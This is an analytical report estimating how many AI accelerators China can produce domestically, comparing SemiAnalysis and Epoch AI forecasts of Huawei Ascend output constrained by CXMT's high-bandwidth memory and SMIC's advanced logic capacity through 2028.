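# How many AI chips China can make on its own: SMIC, Huawei and the memory makers

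## What an AI accelerator is made of and how output is counted

An AI accelerator is a packaged chip, made of processor silicon and memory, that trains or runs AI models. The American company Nvidia is the largest seller. US export controls keep its best products out of China, along with foreign high-bandwidth memory and the most advanced machines for printing circuits. Chinese companies have been building their own supply chain. If other countries stopped training frontier models (the most capable AI models at a given time) for some years and China carried on, how many useful chips could that supply chain add each year?

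China would start from well behind. According to *AI chips*, an overview by the AI research institute Epoch AI, 72% of the AI computing power sold since 2022 has ended up in the United States and about 10% in China, including Chinese-made chips. Huawei, China's main designer of accelerators, acknowledged at its Connect conference in September 2026 that supply cannot keep up with demand, according to Peddie (2026) in *Huawei pulls Ascend roadmap forward again*. The constraint is therefore how much the factories can make, and the published figures for that are harder to compare than they seem.

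### The companies

Huawei, which designs the Ascend line of accelerators, accounted for about 812,000 of the 1.65 million AI cards that Chinese vendors shipped in 2025, according to figures from the market researcher IDC reported in Khaleej Times' *Chinese chipmakers claim nearly half of local market*. Alibaba's chip unit T-Head came second with roughly 265,000. Baidu's Kunlunxin and the designer Cambricon also sell accelerators. These companies rely on the same few manufacturers, so making more chips for one can mean making fewer for another.

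SMIC, China's leading foundry (a company that manufactures chips to other firms' designs), makes the processor silicon, though Huawei may not always depend on it. In *Huawei Ascend Production Ramp*, a study from the semiconductor research firm SemiAnalysis, Patel, Kourabi and colleagues (2025) describe a network of new factories that they believe Huawei owns and operates. They say that all high-volume production still went through SMIC when they wrote.

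The memory is supposed to come from CXMT, China's largest memory manufacturer. CXMT already makes ordinary computer memory in bulk, but it and a smaller firm, XMC, are only beginning to produce high-bandwidth memory in quantity. Packaging companies such as JCET, Tongfu and Huatian assemble the parts. China has decades of experience in packaging because foreign chip companies have long sent their assembly work there. JCET and Tongfu are also building capacity to stack CXMT's memory, a job that the big Korean and American memory makers do in-house.

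### From wafer to data center

An accelerator starts as two sets of silicon wafers in two factories. In one, SMIC prints many copies of a circuit onto each wafer, then cuts the wafer into rectangles called dies. A large die is more likely to have a defect than a small one, which is probably why Huawei's newer chip uses smaller dies. The Ascend 910C, Huawei's best chip of 2025, has two logic dies of about 665 square millimeters each, while the Ascend 950 of 2026 has two of about 400. Epoch AI attributes the shrinkage to Huawei's growing reliance on SMIC, whose process is less mature than that of the Taiwanese foundry TSMC. Tom's Hardware's *Huawei braces for $12 billion in AI chip revenue* reports that SMIC makes the 950PR, the first version of the Ascend 950, on a process called N+3. This is SMIC's most advanced process in mass production.

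Meanwhile, a memory maker turns its own wafers into memory dies. Either it or a packaging firm then stacks the dies and connects them vertically to form high-bandwidth memory (HBM), which feeds data to the processor much faster than ordinary memory on a circuit board could. In the Ascend 910 generation, two identical compute dies share eight of these memory stacks inside one package, according to Huawei's 2025 paper *Serving Large Language Models on Huawei CloudMatrix384*.

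The packaging firm sets the logic dies and the memory stacks side by side on an interposer, a slab of silicon with dense wiring, and connects them. A failure at this step is expensive because it can ruin good dies and good memory. Industry sources told CSIS, a Washington think tank, that about 75% of 910Cs made it through advanced packaging, as relayed by TrendForce (2025). Epoch AI uses 80% in part of its modeling, and neither figure comes from Huawei.

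*Huawei Cloud Model-as-a-Service on the CloudMatrix384 SuperPod* (2025) describes the CloudMatrix384, a large system of 48 servers with eight finished 910Cs in each. That makes 384 chips per system, or 768 logic dies and 3,072 memory stacks (own arithmetic). Its successor, due in late 2026, is to connect up to 8,192 chips.

Epoch AI assumes five months between the start of a wafer and the finished chip, so the chips finished in a calendar year come from wafers started between roughly August of the year before and July (own arithmetic). Analysts' capacity figures often describe the end of a year, when a growing factory's capacity is highest. Multiplying CXMT's monthly HBM capacity at the end of 2026 by twelve would therefore greatly overstate its 2026 output. Correcting for the growth in capacity during the year and for the five-month delay cuts Epoch AI's estimate of Huawei's 2026 output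 from Chinese-made HBM by a factor of four.

### The scarcest input sets output

A package with one part missing is worth nothing, so for any one chip design:

*finished units = the smaller of (good logic dies ÷ dies per unit) and (good memory stacks ÷ stacks per unit), × packaging yield*

Packaging yield is the share of assembled packages that work. Suppose China had 2 million good logic dies and 4 million good memory stacks in one year, all meant for 910Cs. At two dies per package, the dies would be enough for a million packages, but at eight stacks per package, the memory would be enough for only 500,000. With a packaging yield of 80%, the year would end with 400,000 working chips and a million good dies in storage. Another million stacks would add 100,000 working chips, while more wafers from SMIC would add none.

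A memory shortage seems to have limited output in 2025. Patel and colleagues expected SMIC to make enough dies that year for a million 910Cs and almost half a million of the older 910Bs, but they forecast a combined total of only 805,000 finished chips, some with dies from TSMC, because there was not enough memory. For 2026 they expected about 2 million memory stacks from CXMT, which they thought would be enough for 250,000 to 300,000 910Cs. At eight stacks per chip, 2 million stacks are enough for 250,000 chips, so their lower figure doesn't allow for any packaging losses. At an 80% packaging yield, the total would be 200,000 (own arithmetic).

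Huawei can choose the two divisors in the formula, within limits. The 950DT, the version of the new chip meant for memory-intensive work, has four memory sites, while the 910C has eight. Two million stacks would then be enough for 500,000 packages before losses (own arithmetic), provided that each stack had enough capacity. The smaller configuration of the 950DT needs four stacks of 24 gigabytes each, and much of Huawei's older stock holds 16. The 950PR probably uses no HBM. Epoch AI infers that it uses something close to LPDDR, a cheaper and slower memory that CXMT can already make in volume, based on the chip's bandwidth and a purported photograph in which the memory sits too far from the compute dies to be HBM.

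So the formula has to be applied to each design separately, and all the designs share the same supply of logic dies. When HBM runs short, Huawei can keep its unit count up by moving dies into 950PRs, which have less than half the memory bandwidth of 950DTs. Forecasters of Chinese output have to decide whether to count such chips, and some of the disagreement over whether memory or logic is the limit comes from that decision.

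### Dies, packages, shipments and computing power

In September 2025 Bloomberg reported Huawei's production plans, citing anonymous sources. Asia Business Daily's *Huawei to Double Advanced AI Chip Production Next Year* gives the totals as at most 1 million dies in 2025 and around 1.6 million in 2026, including inventory. A 910C or a 950 needs two compute dies, so 1 million dies make at most 500,000 of these packages and 1.6 million make at most 800,000, before any losses in packaging. The Wall Street Journal later reported that Huawei expected to ship 1.5 million Ascend units in 2026, nearly twice the 800,000 packages that 1.6 million dies could make.

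The number of chips that a million dies can make depends on how many go into the older 910B, which uses one die where the 910C uses two of the same kind. Bloomberg's sources put 910C production in 2025 at about half of the 600,000 planned for 2026, or about 300,000 chips. Those would use 600,000 dies, and the other 400,000 could have become as many 910Bs, for a total of 700,000 chips (own arithmetic).

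Nvidia has also made the count confusing. When its chief executive, Jensen Huang, spoke of 6 million Blackwell GPUs shipped through October 2025, he was counting the two dies in each package separately, according to Epoch AI's notes on method. The number of packages was 3 million.

Counts of packages can also differ because they are taken at different stages or include different chips. Cambricon, unusually, publishes its volumes. It made 127,673 units in 2025 and sold 117,436. Epoch AI estimates that about 110,000 of those sold were data-center accelerators and the rest were small chips for devices. Estimates for the whole market also depend on which chips are included. DIGITIMES, a Taiwanese technology publisher and research house, expects Chinese vendors to ship 2.123 million "high-end" cloud accelerators in 2026, a rise of 136%, which implies about 900,000 in 2025 (own arithmetic). IDC's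 figure for 2025 is 1.65 million. Most of the gap is presumably lower-end cards that DIGITIMES leaves out. Epoch AI's *AI Chip Sales*, a public database, aims to track chips that are delivered and ready to install, so some of the chips it counts will not yet be running in a data center.

None of these counts allows for one chip being stronger than another. The usual correction is the H100-equivalent, after the Nvidia chip that was most widely used in 2023 and 2024. The method is to take the peak number of dense 8-bit operations that a chip can perform each second, divide it by the H100's 1,979 trillion, and multiply by the number of chips. ("Dense" excludes the higher speeds that some chips reach by skipping zeros.) The Ascend 950DT is rated at 1 PFLOP, a thousand trillion operations a second, in the 8-bit format FP8:

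*1 ÷ 1.979 ≈ 0.51*

A 950DT thus counts as about half an H100, and a million of them as about 505,000 H100-equivalents. The older 910C has no native FP8, so Epoch AI compares it with the H100 at 16 bits. The 910C performs 780 to 800 trillion operations per second and the H100 989 trillion, which makes a 910C about 0.8 H100-equivalents. Measured this way, Huawei's new chip is weaker than the one it replaces. It also has much less logic silicon, about 800 square millimeters against 1,330, and its computing power per square millimeter is almost the same (own arithmetic). Switching from 910Cs to 950s therefore increases the number of chips more than the amount of computing.

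The gap between Huawei and Nvidia depends heavily on how output is counted. By Epoch AI's median estimates for 2026, Huawei makes 1.5 million units to Nvidia's 5.9 million, about a quarter as many. Measured in H100-equivalents, Huawei's output is 880,000 to Nvidia's 23 million, or less than 4%.

The H100-equivalent is based on a chip's specification sheet. It leaves out memory, networking and software, and it can greatly understate the usefulness of a chip built for work other than training. The standard example is Nvidia's H20, a chip cut down for the Chinese market. ChinaTalk's *How Much Compute Does China Have?* estimates that China bought about 1.5 million H20s, or only about 224,000 H100-equivalents, although the H20 is arguably better than an H100 at serving a finished model to users. The measure is better suited to training, which is the activity that a pause would stop.

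### Output in 2024 and 2025

Estimates of Huawei's output in 2024 mostly agree. Patel and colleagues estimate 507,000 Ascend units, most of them 910Bs. Epoch AI estimates about 450,000, after comparing several analysts' figures for the 910B alone. Those figures ranged from 400,000 to 450,000, except for the Financial Times's outlier of 200,000.

The estimates for 2025 differ more, and they are easier to compare when converted into dies, with two for each 910C and one for each 910B.

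| Estimate for 2025 | What it counts | Figure | Logic dies implied (own arithmetic) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Patel and colleagues | Units shipped | 805,000 (653,000 910Cs) | 1.46 million |
| Epoch AI | Units | 800,000 (600,000 910Cs) | 1.4 million |
| Bernstein, as cited by Epoch AI | Units | 700,000 (350,000 910Cs) | 1.05 million |
| IDC, in Khaleej Times | Cards shipped | 812,000 | Unknown mix |
| Bloomberg, in Asia Business Daily | Dies, with inventory | At most 1 million | At most 1 million |
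| US Commerce Department, as cited by Epoch AI | Ascend chips | 200,000 | At most 400,000 |

The first two rows are not independent, because Epoch AI relies on SemiAnalysis for its 910C estimate, considering that analysis far more detailed than the rest. IDC's similar count gives some support to a total of about 800,000. The split between the two models is much less certain, and it matters because a 910C has more than twice the computing power of a 910B. Bernstein's mix of models and Bloomberg's die figures match closely, and would imply much less computing power than SemiAnalysis's estimate.

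The Commerce Department's estimate of 200,000 chips is much lower than the others. Epoch AI suggests that the department may have counted only chips made entirely within China. That would explain much of the difference, since the larger totals include chips with dies from TSMC and memory from Korea. If Epoch is right, the department's estimate is the closest to what China could have made alone.

Epoch AI estimates Huawei's output at 180,000 H100-equivalents in 2024 (90% interval 130,000 to 240,000) and 530,000 in 2025 (450,000 to 620,000). Computing power roughly tripled while the number of units less than doubled, because production moved from the 910B to the more powerful 910C. Nvidia sold an estimated 4.5 million units in 2025, five to six for every Ascend, and most of them were more powerful than Huawei's chips.

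## The view that memory supply sets the limit

Analysts at SemiAnalysis and Epoch AI argue that SMIC can make more Ascend dies than China has high-bandwidth memory (HBM) to pair with them. If they are right, new logic factories will add little to China's supply of its better accelerators for several years, and that supply will depend most on how many wafers CXMT turns into HBM.

### SemiAnalysis's forecast for 2026

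In September 2025 Patel and colleagues calculated that Huawei could build more than 5 million Ascend 910Cs in 2026 if memory were no constraint. They expected 2 million memory stacks from CXMT, enough for only 250,000 to 300,000 chips. Each 910C uses two logic dies and eight stacks, so 5 million would need 10 million dies and 40 million stacks (own arithmetic). The expected supply from CXMT was therefore about 5% of the memory that those dies could use.

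The gap is so wide that the conclusion doesn't depend much on SMIC's exact yields. Even if Patel and colleagues overestimated the supply of dies sixteenfold, memory would still have been the limit on 910Cs built with Chinese HBM (own arithmetic). They estimated that even in 2025, Huawei would have shipped 1,175,000 Ascends instead of 805,000 if it had had enough memory.

Proponents of this view found some support in the 2025 US-China trade talks, where Beijing asked Washington to loosen its controls on HBM. By their account, Beijing did not ask for lithography machines or more access to TSMC. This is decent evidence that Chinese officials considered the memory shortage more urgent, though negotiators also tend to ask for things they have some chance of getting.

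For their 2026 forecast, Patel and colleagues also assumed that little new foreign memory would reach China once the existing stock ran out, which they expected around the end of 2025, and that Huawei would keep putting HBM on its accelerators. They considered slower memory, including LPDDR, but judged it unsuitable for leading language models trained with modern reinforcement learning and for serving models at scale. They concluded that without more foreign HBM, Huawei would make fewer than 1 million Ascends in 2026, and fewer than it had made in 2025.

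### How Epoch AI gets to 1.5 million chips

Epoch AI also considers HBM the bottleneck, but its median estimate for 2026 is 1.5 million Ascend chips, about five times as many as Patel and colleagues thought Chinese HBM could support. Epoch reached this estimate by considering where the memory for each type of chip comes from.

| Chip | Memory | Units | H100-equivalents per unit | H100-equivalents (own arithmetic) |
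|---|---|---|---|---|
| 950PR | Probably not HBM; could be Chinese | 750,000 | 0.505 | 379,000 |
| 910C | Foreign HBM, from the stockpile or smuggled in 2025 | 430,000 | 0.789 | 339,000 |
| 950DT | Chinese HBM from CXMT and XMC | 240,000 | 0.505 | 121,000 |
| 950DT | HBM smuggled in 2026 | 80,000 | 0.505 | 40,000 |
| Total | | 1,500,000 | | about 880,000 |

The 950PR and 950DT have the same compute dies, so one counts for as much as the other. The table uses a speed of 780 trillion operations per second for the 910C. Tom's Hardware puts it at up to 800 trillion, which would add about 9,000 H100-equivalents. The table's total matches Epoch's published figure of 880,000 H100-equivalents.

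That is 3.8% of the 23 million H100-equivalents that Epoch expects from Nvidia, whose chips, mostly Blackwell Ultra and Rubin, average about 3.9 H100-equivalents each (own arithmetic). The share reaches at most 6% at the extremes of Epoch's confidence intervals.

Little of this computing power depends on Chinese high-bandwidth memory (HBM). The 240,000 950DTs with memory from CXMT and XMC supply 14% of Huawei's total and equal about 0.5% of Nvidia's output (own arithmetic). They are Huawei's domestic-HBM output, meaning the accelerators it could build with only Chinese-made HBM. Other Chinese designers also use some of CXMT's HBM, so the national total is higher. If the 950PRs' memory is also Chinese, including them brings Huawei's figure to about 500,000 H100-equivalents, or 2.2% of Nvidia's output. The 910Cs are a one-time contribution because they rely on a stockpile of foreign HBM that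 Epoch expects to run out in 2026.

The largest figure in the table comes from a Huawei plan. In March 2026 RTHK (2026), Hong Kong's public broadcaster, carried a report in which two insiders said that Huawei intended to ship around 750,000 950PRs that year, with mass production starting in April and full-scale shipments in the second half. Epoch uses that number and notes that its total is close to the 1.5 million Ascends that the Wall Street Journal says Huawei expects to ship. Because half of Epoch's total is itself a Huawei plan, this comparison is partly between two Huawei plans.

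The two totals may not describe the same chips, either. *華為逆襲 AI晶片出貨拚倍增*, in the Taiwanese newspaper UDN, summarizes the Journal's report as about 1.5 million Ascends, of which about 750,000 are 950s. Epoch puts the number of 950s at 1,070,000. If the other 750,000 chips in the Journal's total were all 910Cs, they would need 6 million stacks of memory (own arithmetic), far more than Epoch thinks Huawei has left. Some could be older 910Bs, which need half as much, or the Journal's sources may have meant only the 950PR. Until someone publishes a breakdown, the match between the totals only weakly supports Epoch's mix of chips.

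The type of memory on the 950PR is also uncertain. Epoch infers that it is close to LPDDR but allows that it could be a custom design between ordinary memory and HBM. But Tom's Hardware's *The state of China's memory industry in 2026* (2026), a survey from November, describes Huawei's Atlas 350 card, which is built on the 950PR, as carrying 112 gigabytes of HBM. At that capacity, 750,000 cards would hold 84 million gigabytes, 3.6 times as much as the 240,000 units of the 950DT with Chinese HBM (own arithmetic). If all of it were real HBM from Chinese factories, Epoch would have missed most of China's HBM production.

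Epoch's reading is more likely. The same survey found that no Chinese manufacturer could yet make HBM in volume, which is hard to reconcile with 84 million gigabytes of it. The 950PR also has half the memory bandwidth of the 910C. Huawei has said it would offer two HBMs of its own, so it may be using the name for a slower product than the rest of the industry does. A teardown of the card would show whether Epoch is right.

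### From memory wafers to finished chips

Epoch's forecast to 2028 covers only what Huawei could build with HBM from CXMT and XMC. It leaves out the stockpile, smuggled memory and chips such as the 950PR.

Epoch starts with the number of wafers that CXMT devotes to HBM, for which it relies on SemiAnalysis. Wang, Xie and Patel (2026), in *China’s CXMT Is Set to Challenge DRAM Incumbents*, estimated that only 5,000 of CXMT's 265,000 monthly wafers went to HBM at the end of 2025. They expected 30,000 a year later, then 55,000, then 100,000. The last two rows below are a rough reconstruction of the model's next steps, assuming that HBM capacity grows in a straight line between the year-end figures, from zero at the end of 2024.

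| | 2025 | 2026 | 2027 | 2028 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| CXMT's wafers per month, at year-end | 265,000 | 350,000 | 420,000 | 500,000 |
| Wafers per month for HBM, at year-end | 5,000 | 30,000 | 55,000 | 100,000 |
| HBM's share of CXMT's wafers | 2% | 9% | 13% | 20% |
| Huawei's share of CXMT's HBM (Epoch AI) | – | 75% | 70% | 65% |
| CXMT's HBM wafers behind the chips finished that year (own arithmetic) | – | 105,000 | 385,000 | 725,000 |
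| Wafers behind Huawei's chips, with XMC (own arithmetic) | – | 90,000 | 310,000 | 545,000 |

The five-month lag matters most in 2026, because CXMT started the wafers for that year's chips when its HBM lines were running well below the year-end rate of 30,000 wafers a month. In later years, capacity grows by a smaller percentage.

Epoch lowers Huawei's share of CXMT's HBM from 75% to 65% because Cambricon, Biren, Baidu and Alibaba are increasing production of their own accelerators and want the same memory. It then adds XMC, which it assumes makes a tenth as much HBM as CXMT and sells all of it to Huawei. On these assumptions, XMC would supply about 12% of Huawei's Chinese HBM in 2026 (own arithmetic), although Tom's Hardware found no confirmation that XMC's HBM line had produced anything.

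Most of the silicon on these wafers never reaches a customer. Wang and colleagues model CXMT's HBM3 in stacks of eight dies. They assume that 35% of the memory dies work when they come off the wafer and that 70% of the output then survives stacking and assembly:

*0.35 × 0.70 ≈ 0.25*

Taller stacks should have lower yields, since each added die can crack or bond badly. That is one reason Epoch assumes that the 950DTs of 2026 are the 96-gigabyte version, which appears to use stacks of eight dies instead of twelve. Epoch also expects yields to improve by 2028.

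The last step divides the working memory by the amount each chip needs. Huawei's estimated output rises from about 121,000 H100-equivalents in 2026 to just under 1 million in 2028. Epoch expects Nvidia to produce nearly 100 million in 2028, so Huawei's output would be around 1% of Nvidia's. Even at the extremes of Epoch's intervals, Nvidia would make more than 20 times as much as Huawei.

Epoch's forecast for 2028 implies a domestic memory supply for Huawei of about 270 million gigabytes that year. Epoch estimates that smuggling in ten times that supply would cost over $40 billion, at $15 a gigabyte. The 240,000 950DTs of 2026 hold 23 million gigabytes, so usable memory grows about twelvefold in two years (own arithmetic). The number of Huawei's wafers grows only sixfold. For the forecast to hold, each wafer must therefore deliver nearly twice as much usable memory in 2028 as in 2026, through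 better yields or denser dies.

Computing power grows about eightfold, less than memory does, because Huawei's newer chips carry more memory per unit of computing power. The 96-gigabyte 950DT has about 190 gigabytes per H100-equivalent, while the 2028 figures imply about 270. At the 950DT's ratio, the 2028 memory supply would support 1.4 million H100-equivalents (own arithmetic). The memory limit therefore depends partly on how Huawei designs its chips. Epoch points out that Huawei could build chips with less memory relative to their computing power, but these would need more logic per gigabyte and could move the bottleneck to SMIC.

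The 2028 figure is also low because CXMT is still expanding HBM production that year. At its end-2028 rate, CXMT would process 1.2 million HBM wafers a year, compared with about 725,000 for 2028's chips. With the same yields and chip designs, that would be enough for about 1.6 million H100-equivalents a year (own arithmetic), without any further expansion.

### What Nvidia's lead consists of

Epoch breaks the gap in computing power between Nvidia's output and Huawei's output using domestic HBM into two factors. In 2026 Nvidia has 73 times as much usable HBM, after allowing for yields, and its chips have 2.7 times as much computing power per gigabyte, which makes the gap nearly 200-fold. In 2028 Nvidia has only 11 times as much HBM but 9 times as much computing power per gigabyte, which makes the gap about 100-fold.

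Memory therefore explains most of Nvidia's lead in 2026 but only about half of it in 2028, when Epoch expects weak chips to matter about as much as scarce memory. The effect of weak chips is unusually uncertain because it depends on the Rubin Ultra, which Nvidia has not finished designing. Early reports described it as having a terabyte of memory, while later ones described versions with as little as 192 gigabytes, and Epoch assumes 256. If Nvidia gives each chip more than that, its advantage per gigabyte will be smaller than Epoch estimates.

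Huawei does better when chips are compared by memory bandwidth, which matters a lot for serving models to users. On that measure, Epoch projects that Huawei's output of chips with domestic HBM will rise from the equivalent of 0.3 million H100s in 2026 to 2.8 million in 2028, or from 1.4% of Nvidia's output to 3.2%. That share is still small, but the 2028 output would be much more useful for serving models than the 1 million H100s given by a comparison of arithmetic speed.

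Huawei changed its roadmap in September 2026. According to AsiaOne's *China's Huawei sets 2027 launch for new AI chips* (2026), the company will launch the 960DT in the first quarter of 2027 and the 960PR in the third. Peddie notes that this brings the training version forward by three quarters. However, an earlier launch does not increase the supply of HBM. If that supply is the limit and the 960DT carries more HBM per unit of computing power than the 950DT, switching early could even reduce the total computing power Huawei ships in 2027.

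The 960PR is more of a problem for the forecast. Epoch wrote that, based on the memory specifications in its roadmap through 2029, Huawei did not intend to repeat the 950PR's use of cheaper memory. A second PR chip makes that less certain. If the 960PR also doesn't use HBM, a model that counts only HBM chips will leave out a large part of what Huawei makes in 2027 and 2028.

### How much of CXMT's capacity goes to HBM

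The wafer series is a forecast of how CXMT will use factories it needs mostly for other products. By the end of 2026 the company should be able to process 350,000 wafers a month, of which fewer than one in ten would be used for HBM. Patel and colleagues wrote in 2025 that CXMT could make tens of millions of stacks a year with less than half its capacity, once it had installed the tools HBM requires.

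CXMT has good commercial reasons to hold back on HBM. Memory is in short supply worldwide, and Wang and colleagues estimate that CXMT earns much higher margins on ordinary DRAM than on HBM and gets more than three times as many bits from each wafer. Its main business had a gross margin of almost 85% in the first half of 2026, according to Tom's Hardware. The prospectus for its stock market listing, completed that July, does not mention an HBM project.

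Wang and colleagues say their figures accelerate in 2027 and 2028 partly because they already allow for pressure from the Chinese government to make more HBM, but they don't say how much pressure they assume. Huawei's output in Epoch's model is proportional to the wafers used for HBM. If CXMT gave HBM twice as many wafers, with the same yields, Huawei would make about 2 million H100-equivalents in 2028, twice the model's figure but still only 2% of Nvidia's output (own arithmetic).

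### Shared inputs and outside forecasts

SemiAnalysis and Epoch agree on China's memory supply, but their estimates are not independent, because Epoch takes its HBM wafer series from SemiAnalysis. Epoch also uses SemiAnalysis's wafer estimates for the rest of the world's memory industry to project Nvidia's output. Its estimate of the foreign stockpile matches the 13 million stacks that Patel and colleagues reported. Epoch itself adds the correction for timing, the shares going to Huawei, the allowance for XMC and the breakdown by chip type. If SemiAnalysis has misjudged CXMT, both forecasts are wrong in the same direction.

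Before Epoch AI identified memory as the main limit, it named chip manufacturing and software as the main bottlenecks in an essay on Chinese computing. It attributed the manufacturing bottleneck to export controls on chipmaking equipment.

Morgan Stanley expects CXMT's total capacity to reach 500,000 wafers a month by 2028, according to The Korea Times' *China's memory makers are catching up. What happens when they do?* (2026). This supports SemiAnalysis's identical forecast but doesn't show how much of that capacity will go to HBM.

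The Council on Foreign Relations, an American think tank, used deliberately aggressive assumptions of 2 million Huawei chips in 2026 and 4 million in 2027. It still put Huawei's computing power at 4% of Nvidia's in 2026 and 2% in 2027. Huawei's position relative to Nvidia looks poor on almost any estimate. The number of chips is much less certain, and it matters more than the comparison with Nvidia during a period when other countries have stopped training frontier models.

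Morgan Stanley also forecasts $67 billion of AI chip sales in China in 2030, with 86% going to domestic companies, according to Mint's *Huawei’s Plan to Become China’s Nvidia*. That 86% is about $58 billion, enough to buy roughly 1.5 million accelerator cards at the price Huawei was quoting for the 950DT in September 2026 (own arithmetic). This is only a rough guide, because prices will change and chips will improve by 2030. Still, the bank does not seem to expect Chinese companies to be selling many millions of expensive accelerators by then.

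### How the forecasts have held up

Patel and colleagues were right that HBM would be scarce in 2026 and that CXMT would be slow to relieve the shortage. In June 2026 Wang and colleagues thought CXMT was still struggling to stabilize its supply of eight-die HBM3. Tom's Hardware reported that by late November CXMT had sent samples of HBM3E, the next generation, to several Chinese chip designers and planned limited production by the end of the year. It put yields at only 20% to 30%.

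Price increases also support this view. China Economic Review's *Chinese chipmakers raise prices as memory shortage hits* (2026) relays a Reuters report that Huawei had raised the indicated price of a 950DT card by 20% to 50% in two months, to more than 250,000 yuan (about $37,000). The price of Cambricon's next chip had risen by 20% to 30%. Reuters' sources blamed the soaring cost of HBM. Memory has become more expensive everywhere, so the increases do not prove that HBM limits Huawei's output, but a company with plenty of memory and too few logic dies would be less likely to blame memory costs.

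The prediction that Ascend production would fall in 2026 looks wrong, although full-year figures are not yet available. If Epoch's mix is roughly correct, there were two main reasons. Foreign memory lasted longer than Patel and colleagues expected and went into another 430,000 910Cs. Huawei also designed a chip around the kind of memory they had dismissed, and planned to ship 750,000 units.

Huawei had been more optimistic than SemiAnalysis about the 910C. Bloomberg's *Huawei to double output of AI chip as Nvidia wavers in China* (2025), published in the same month as the SemiAnalysis forecast, reported that the company planned to make about 600,000 in 2026. Those chips would have needed 4.8 million stacks, more than twice CXMT's expected output (own arithmetic), so the plan was feasible only with a lot of foreign memory. Epoch's figure of 430,000 lies between SemiAnalysis's forecast and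 Huawei's plan.

The forecasts differ less in their estimates of what Chinese HBM alone could support than in their totals. Epoch's 240,000 950DTs are slightly fewer than the 250,000 to 300,000 910Cs in the 2025 forecast. But the 950DT is a weaker chip, so Epoch's figure amounts to only 50% to 60% as much computing power (own arithmetic).

Even 240,000 chips now looks high. They need at least 960,000 working HBM stacks from Chinese factories (own arithmetic), and Huawei scheduled the 950DT for the last quarter of 2026. If CXMT and XMC were still not producing HBM in volume in late November, many of the chips will probably arrive in 2027 or depend on smuggled memory. A delay of a few months would not change the forecast for 2028 much, but the ramp would have started behind schedule.

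### If logic or packaging runs out first

Epoch assumes that HBM remains the limit through 2028. It says its figures would still be upper bounds on domestic output if logic dies or advanced packaging ran short first, but this is true only for chips with HBM. In Epoch's estimate for 2026, the 950PRs, whose memory could also be Chinese, have three times the combined computing power of the 950DTs with Chinese HBM. Epoch's figure of 121,000 H100-equivalents is therefore a quarter of what Huawei could make without foreign memory.

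The 950PR also weakens the original argument that China has far more dies than it can use. The 250,000 910Cs that Chinese HBM could supply would use only 500,000 dies. Epoch's mix of 1.5 million chips needs 3 million, before any losses in packaging (own arithmetic). Some of the 910C dies could come from stock, since Patel and colleagues expected SMIC to make more of them in 2025 than Huawei could use. But the 950s need more than 2 million new dies made on SMIC's N+3 process. SemiAnalysis's estimate of the die supply is high enough for that, but Bloomberg reported a plan for at most 1.6 million dies of all kinds in 2026, which would be too few.

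Tom's Hardware reports that the planned 950PR output of 750,000 will probably fall short of demand, and that Huawei's ability to fill its orders depends on SMIC. If HBM were the only shortage, Huawei could make enough 950PRs to meet that demand. Packaging or the price of ordinary memory could also be limiting output, but the most likely explanation is that different shortages limit the two versions of the 950, with too little HBM for the 950DT and too few logic dies for the 950PR.

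At least one important customer sees logic chips as a tighter limit than memory. Liang Wenfeng, the founder of the Chinese AI company DeepSeek, told investors in 2026 that production capacity was the constraint on Chinese accelerators through 2028, and that hardware design and software were not a problem. UDN reports him as saying that the most conspicuous weakness was the shortage of capacity on advanced manufacturing processes.

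## The view that logic wafers set the limit

If Liang Wenfeng is right, China's accelerator output depends mainly on how many wafers SMIC can process on its most advanced lines, how many working dies it gets from each wafer, and how it divides them among its customers. SMIC publishes none of these figures. Outside estimates of its advanced capacity around the start of 2026 range from under 20,000 to about 50,000 wafers a month. The case for a logic shortage is strong at the low end of that range and weak at the high end.

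### One foundry and many customers

SMIC is China's only 7nm-class foundry, according to James (2026) in *SMIC posts record $3B quarter and hikes wafer prices*. In *China's AI chip race leaves 15 chipmakers chasing SMIC's 7nm capacity*, DIGITIMES journalists Liang and Li (2026) write that SMIC's limited capacity constrains China's effort to replace Nvidia more immediately than the ability to design chips does.

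In November 2025 the Wall Street Journal reported that the Chinese government was rationing SMIC's capacity so that Huawei's orders came first, according to a letter from the chairman of the House Select Committee on China (2025) to the US commerce secretary. If the Journal was right, advanced wafers were scarce at almost exactly the time when SemiAnalysis expected SMIC to stop being the bottleneck. The state will also coordinate the allocation of future capacity, according to VnEconomy's *Trung Quốc sẽ tăng gấp 5 lần sản lượng chip tiên tiến*, a Vietnamese summary of reporting by Nikkei. Huawei is to get the most, followed by Cambricon, Alibaba's T-Head and the graphics chip designer Moore Threads.

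SMIC's high overall utilization is weaker evidence for this view than it looks, because much of its capacity makes older and simpler chips. The company used 93.7% of its capacity in the second quarter of 2026, according to James, and 97.3% in the third, according to the Hong Kong newspaper The Standard. Global Times' *Chinese chip giant SMIC's Q2 net profit jumps nearly 262%* (2026) quotes a Beijing researcher who said that AI systems need many supporting chips, such as power-management chips, and that these mostly use processes of 28 nm and above, which are SMIC's core business. Global Times' *SMIC’s Q3 net profit more than doubles as domestic chip substitution accelerates* reports that SMIC's co-chief executive, Zhao Haijun, also named power, specialty memory and controller chips when he explained why third-quarter demand had beaten expectations. SMIC doesn't publish a utilization rate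 for its 7nm-class lines, and that rate could differ a lot from the average.

### Printing fine features without EUV

SMIC's two main advanced processes are N+2 and N+3. Huawei returned to high-end phones in August 2023 with the Kirin 9000S, a processor made on N+2. SemiAnalysis compared one of the Kirin's cores with the same core in a Qualcomm chip made on Samsung's 4LPX process and found about the same performance and power consumption. SMIC's process was therefore better than most people in the West had realized, although Samsung's was a poor one to compare it with.

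N+3 is denser than N+2. *Huawei Kirin 9030 shows SMIC's 7nm gains and ongoing efficiency gap* (Lee, 2026) describes it as 7nm-class, based on a teardown of a newer Huawei phone chip, though some press reports call it equivalent to 5 nm. The teardown showed that density had improved but that energy efficiency was far behind that of foreign processes. N+2 may still be easier to manufacture. Even after N+3 appeared, TrendForce judged N+2 to be China's most stable and highest-yielding advanced process.

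Both processes have to work around a limit in optics. To make one layer of a chip, a lithography machine projects a pattern through a mask onto a wafer with a light-sensitive coating. After a chemical bath removes part of the coating, an etching machine cuts the pattern into the material underneath. The light and the lens determine how close together the lines can be:

*smallest half-pitch = k₁ × wavelength ÷ numerical aperture*

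The half-pitch is half the distance from one line to the next. The numerical aperture describes how wide a cone of light the lens can handle, and k₁ is a factor that cannot go below 0.25 in a single exposure. The best DUV machines use light of 193 nm and have an aperture of 1.35, so their smallest half-pitch is about 36 nm, or one line every 72 nm. Standard EUV machines use light of 13.5 nm and have an aperture of 0.33, which allows one line about every 20 nm. The finest wires in a 7nm-class chip repeat roughly every 40 nm, so a DUV machine, unlike an EUV machine, cannot print them in one exposure.

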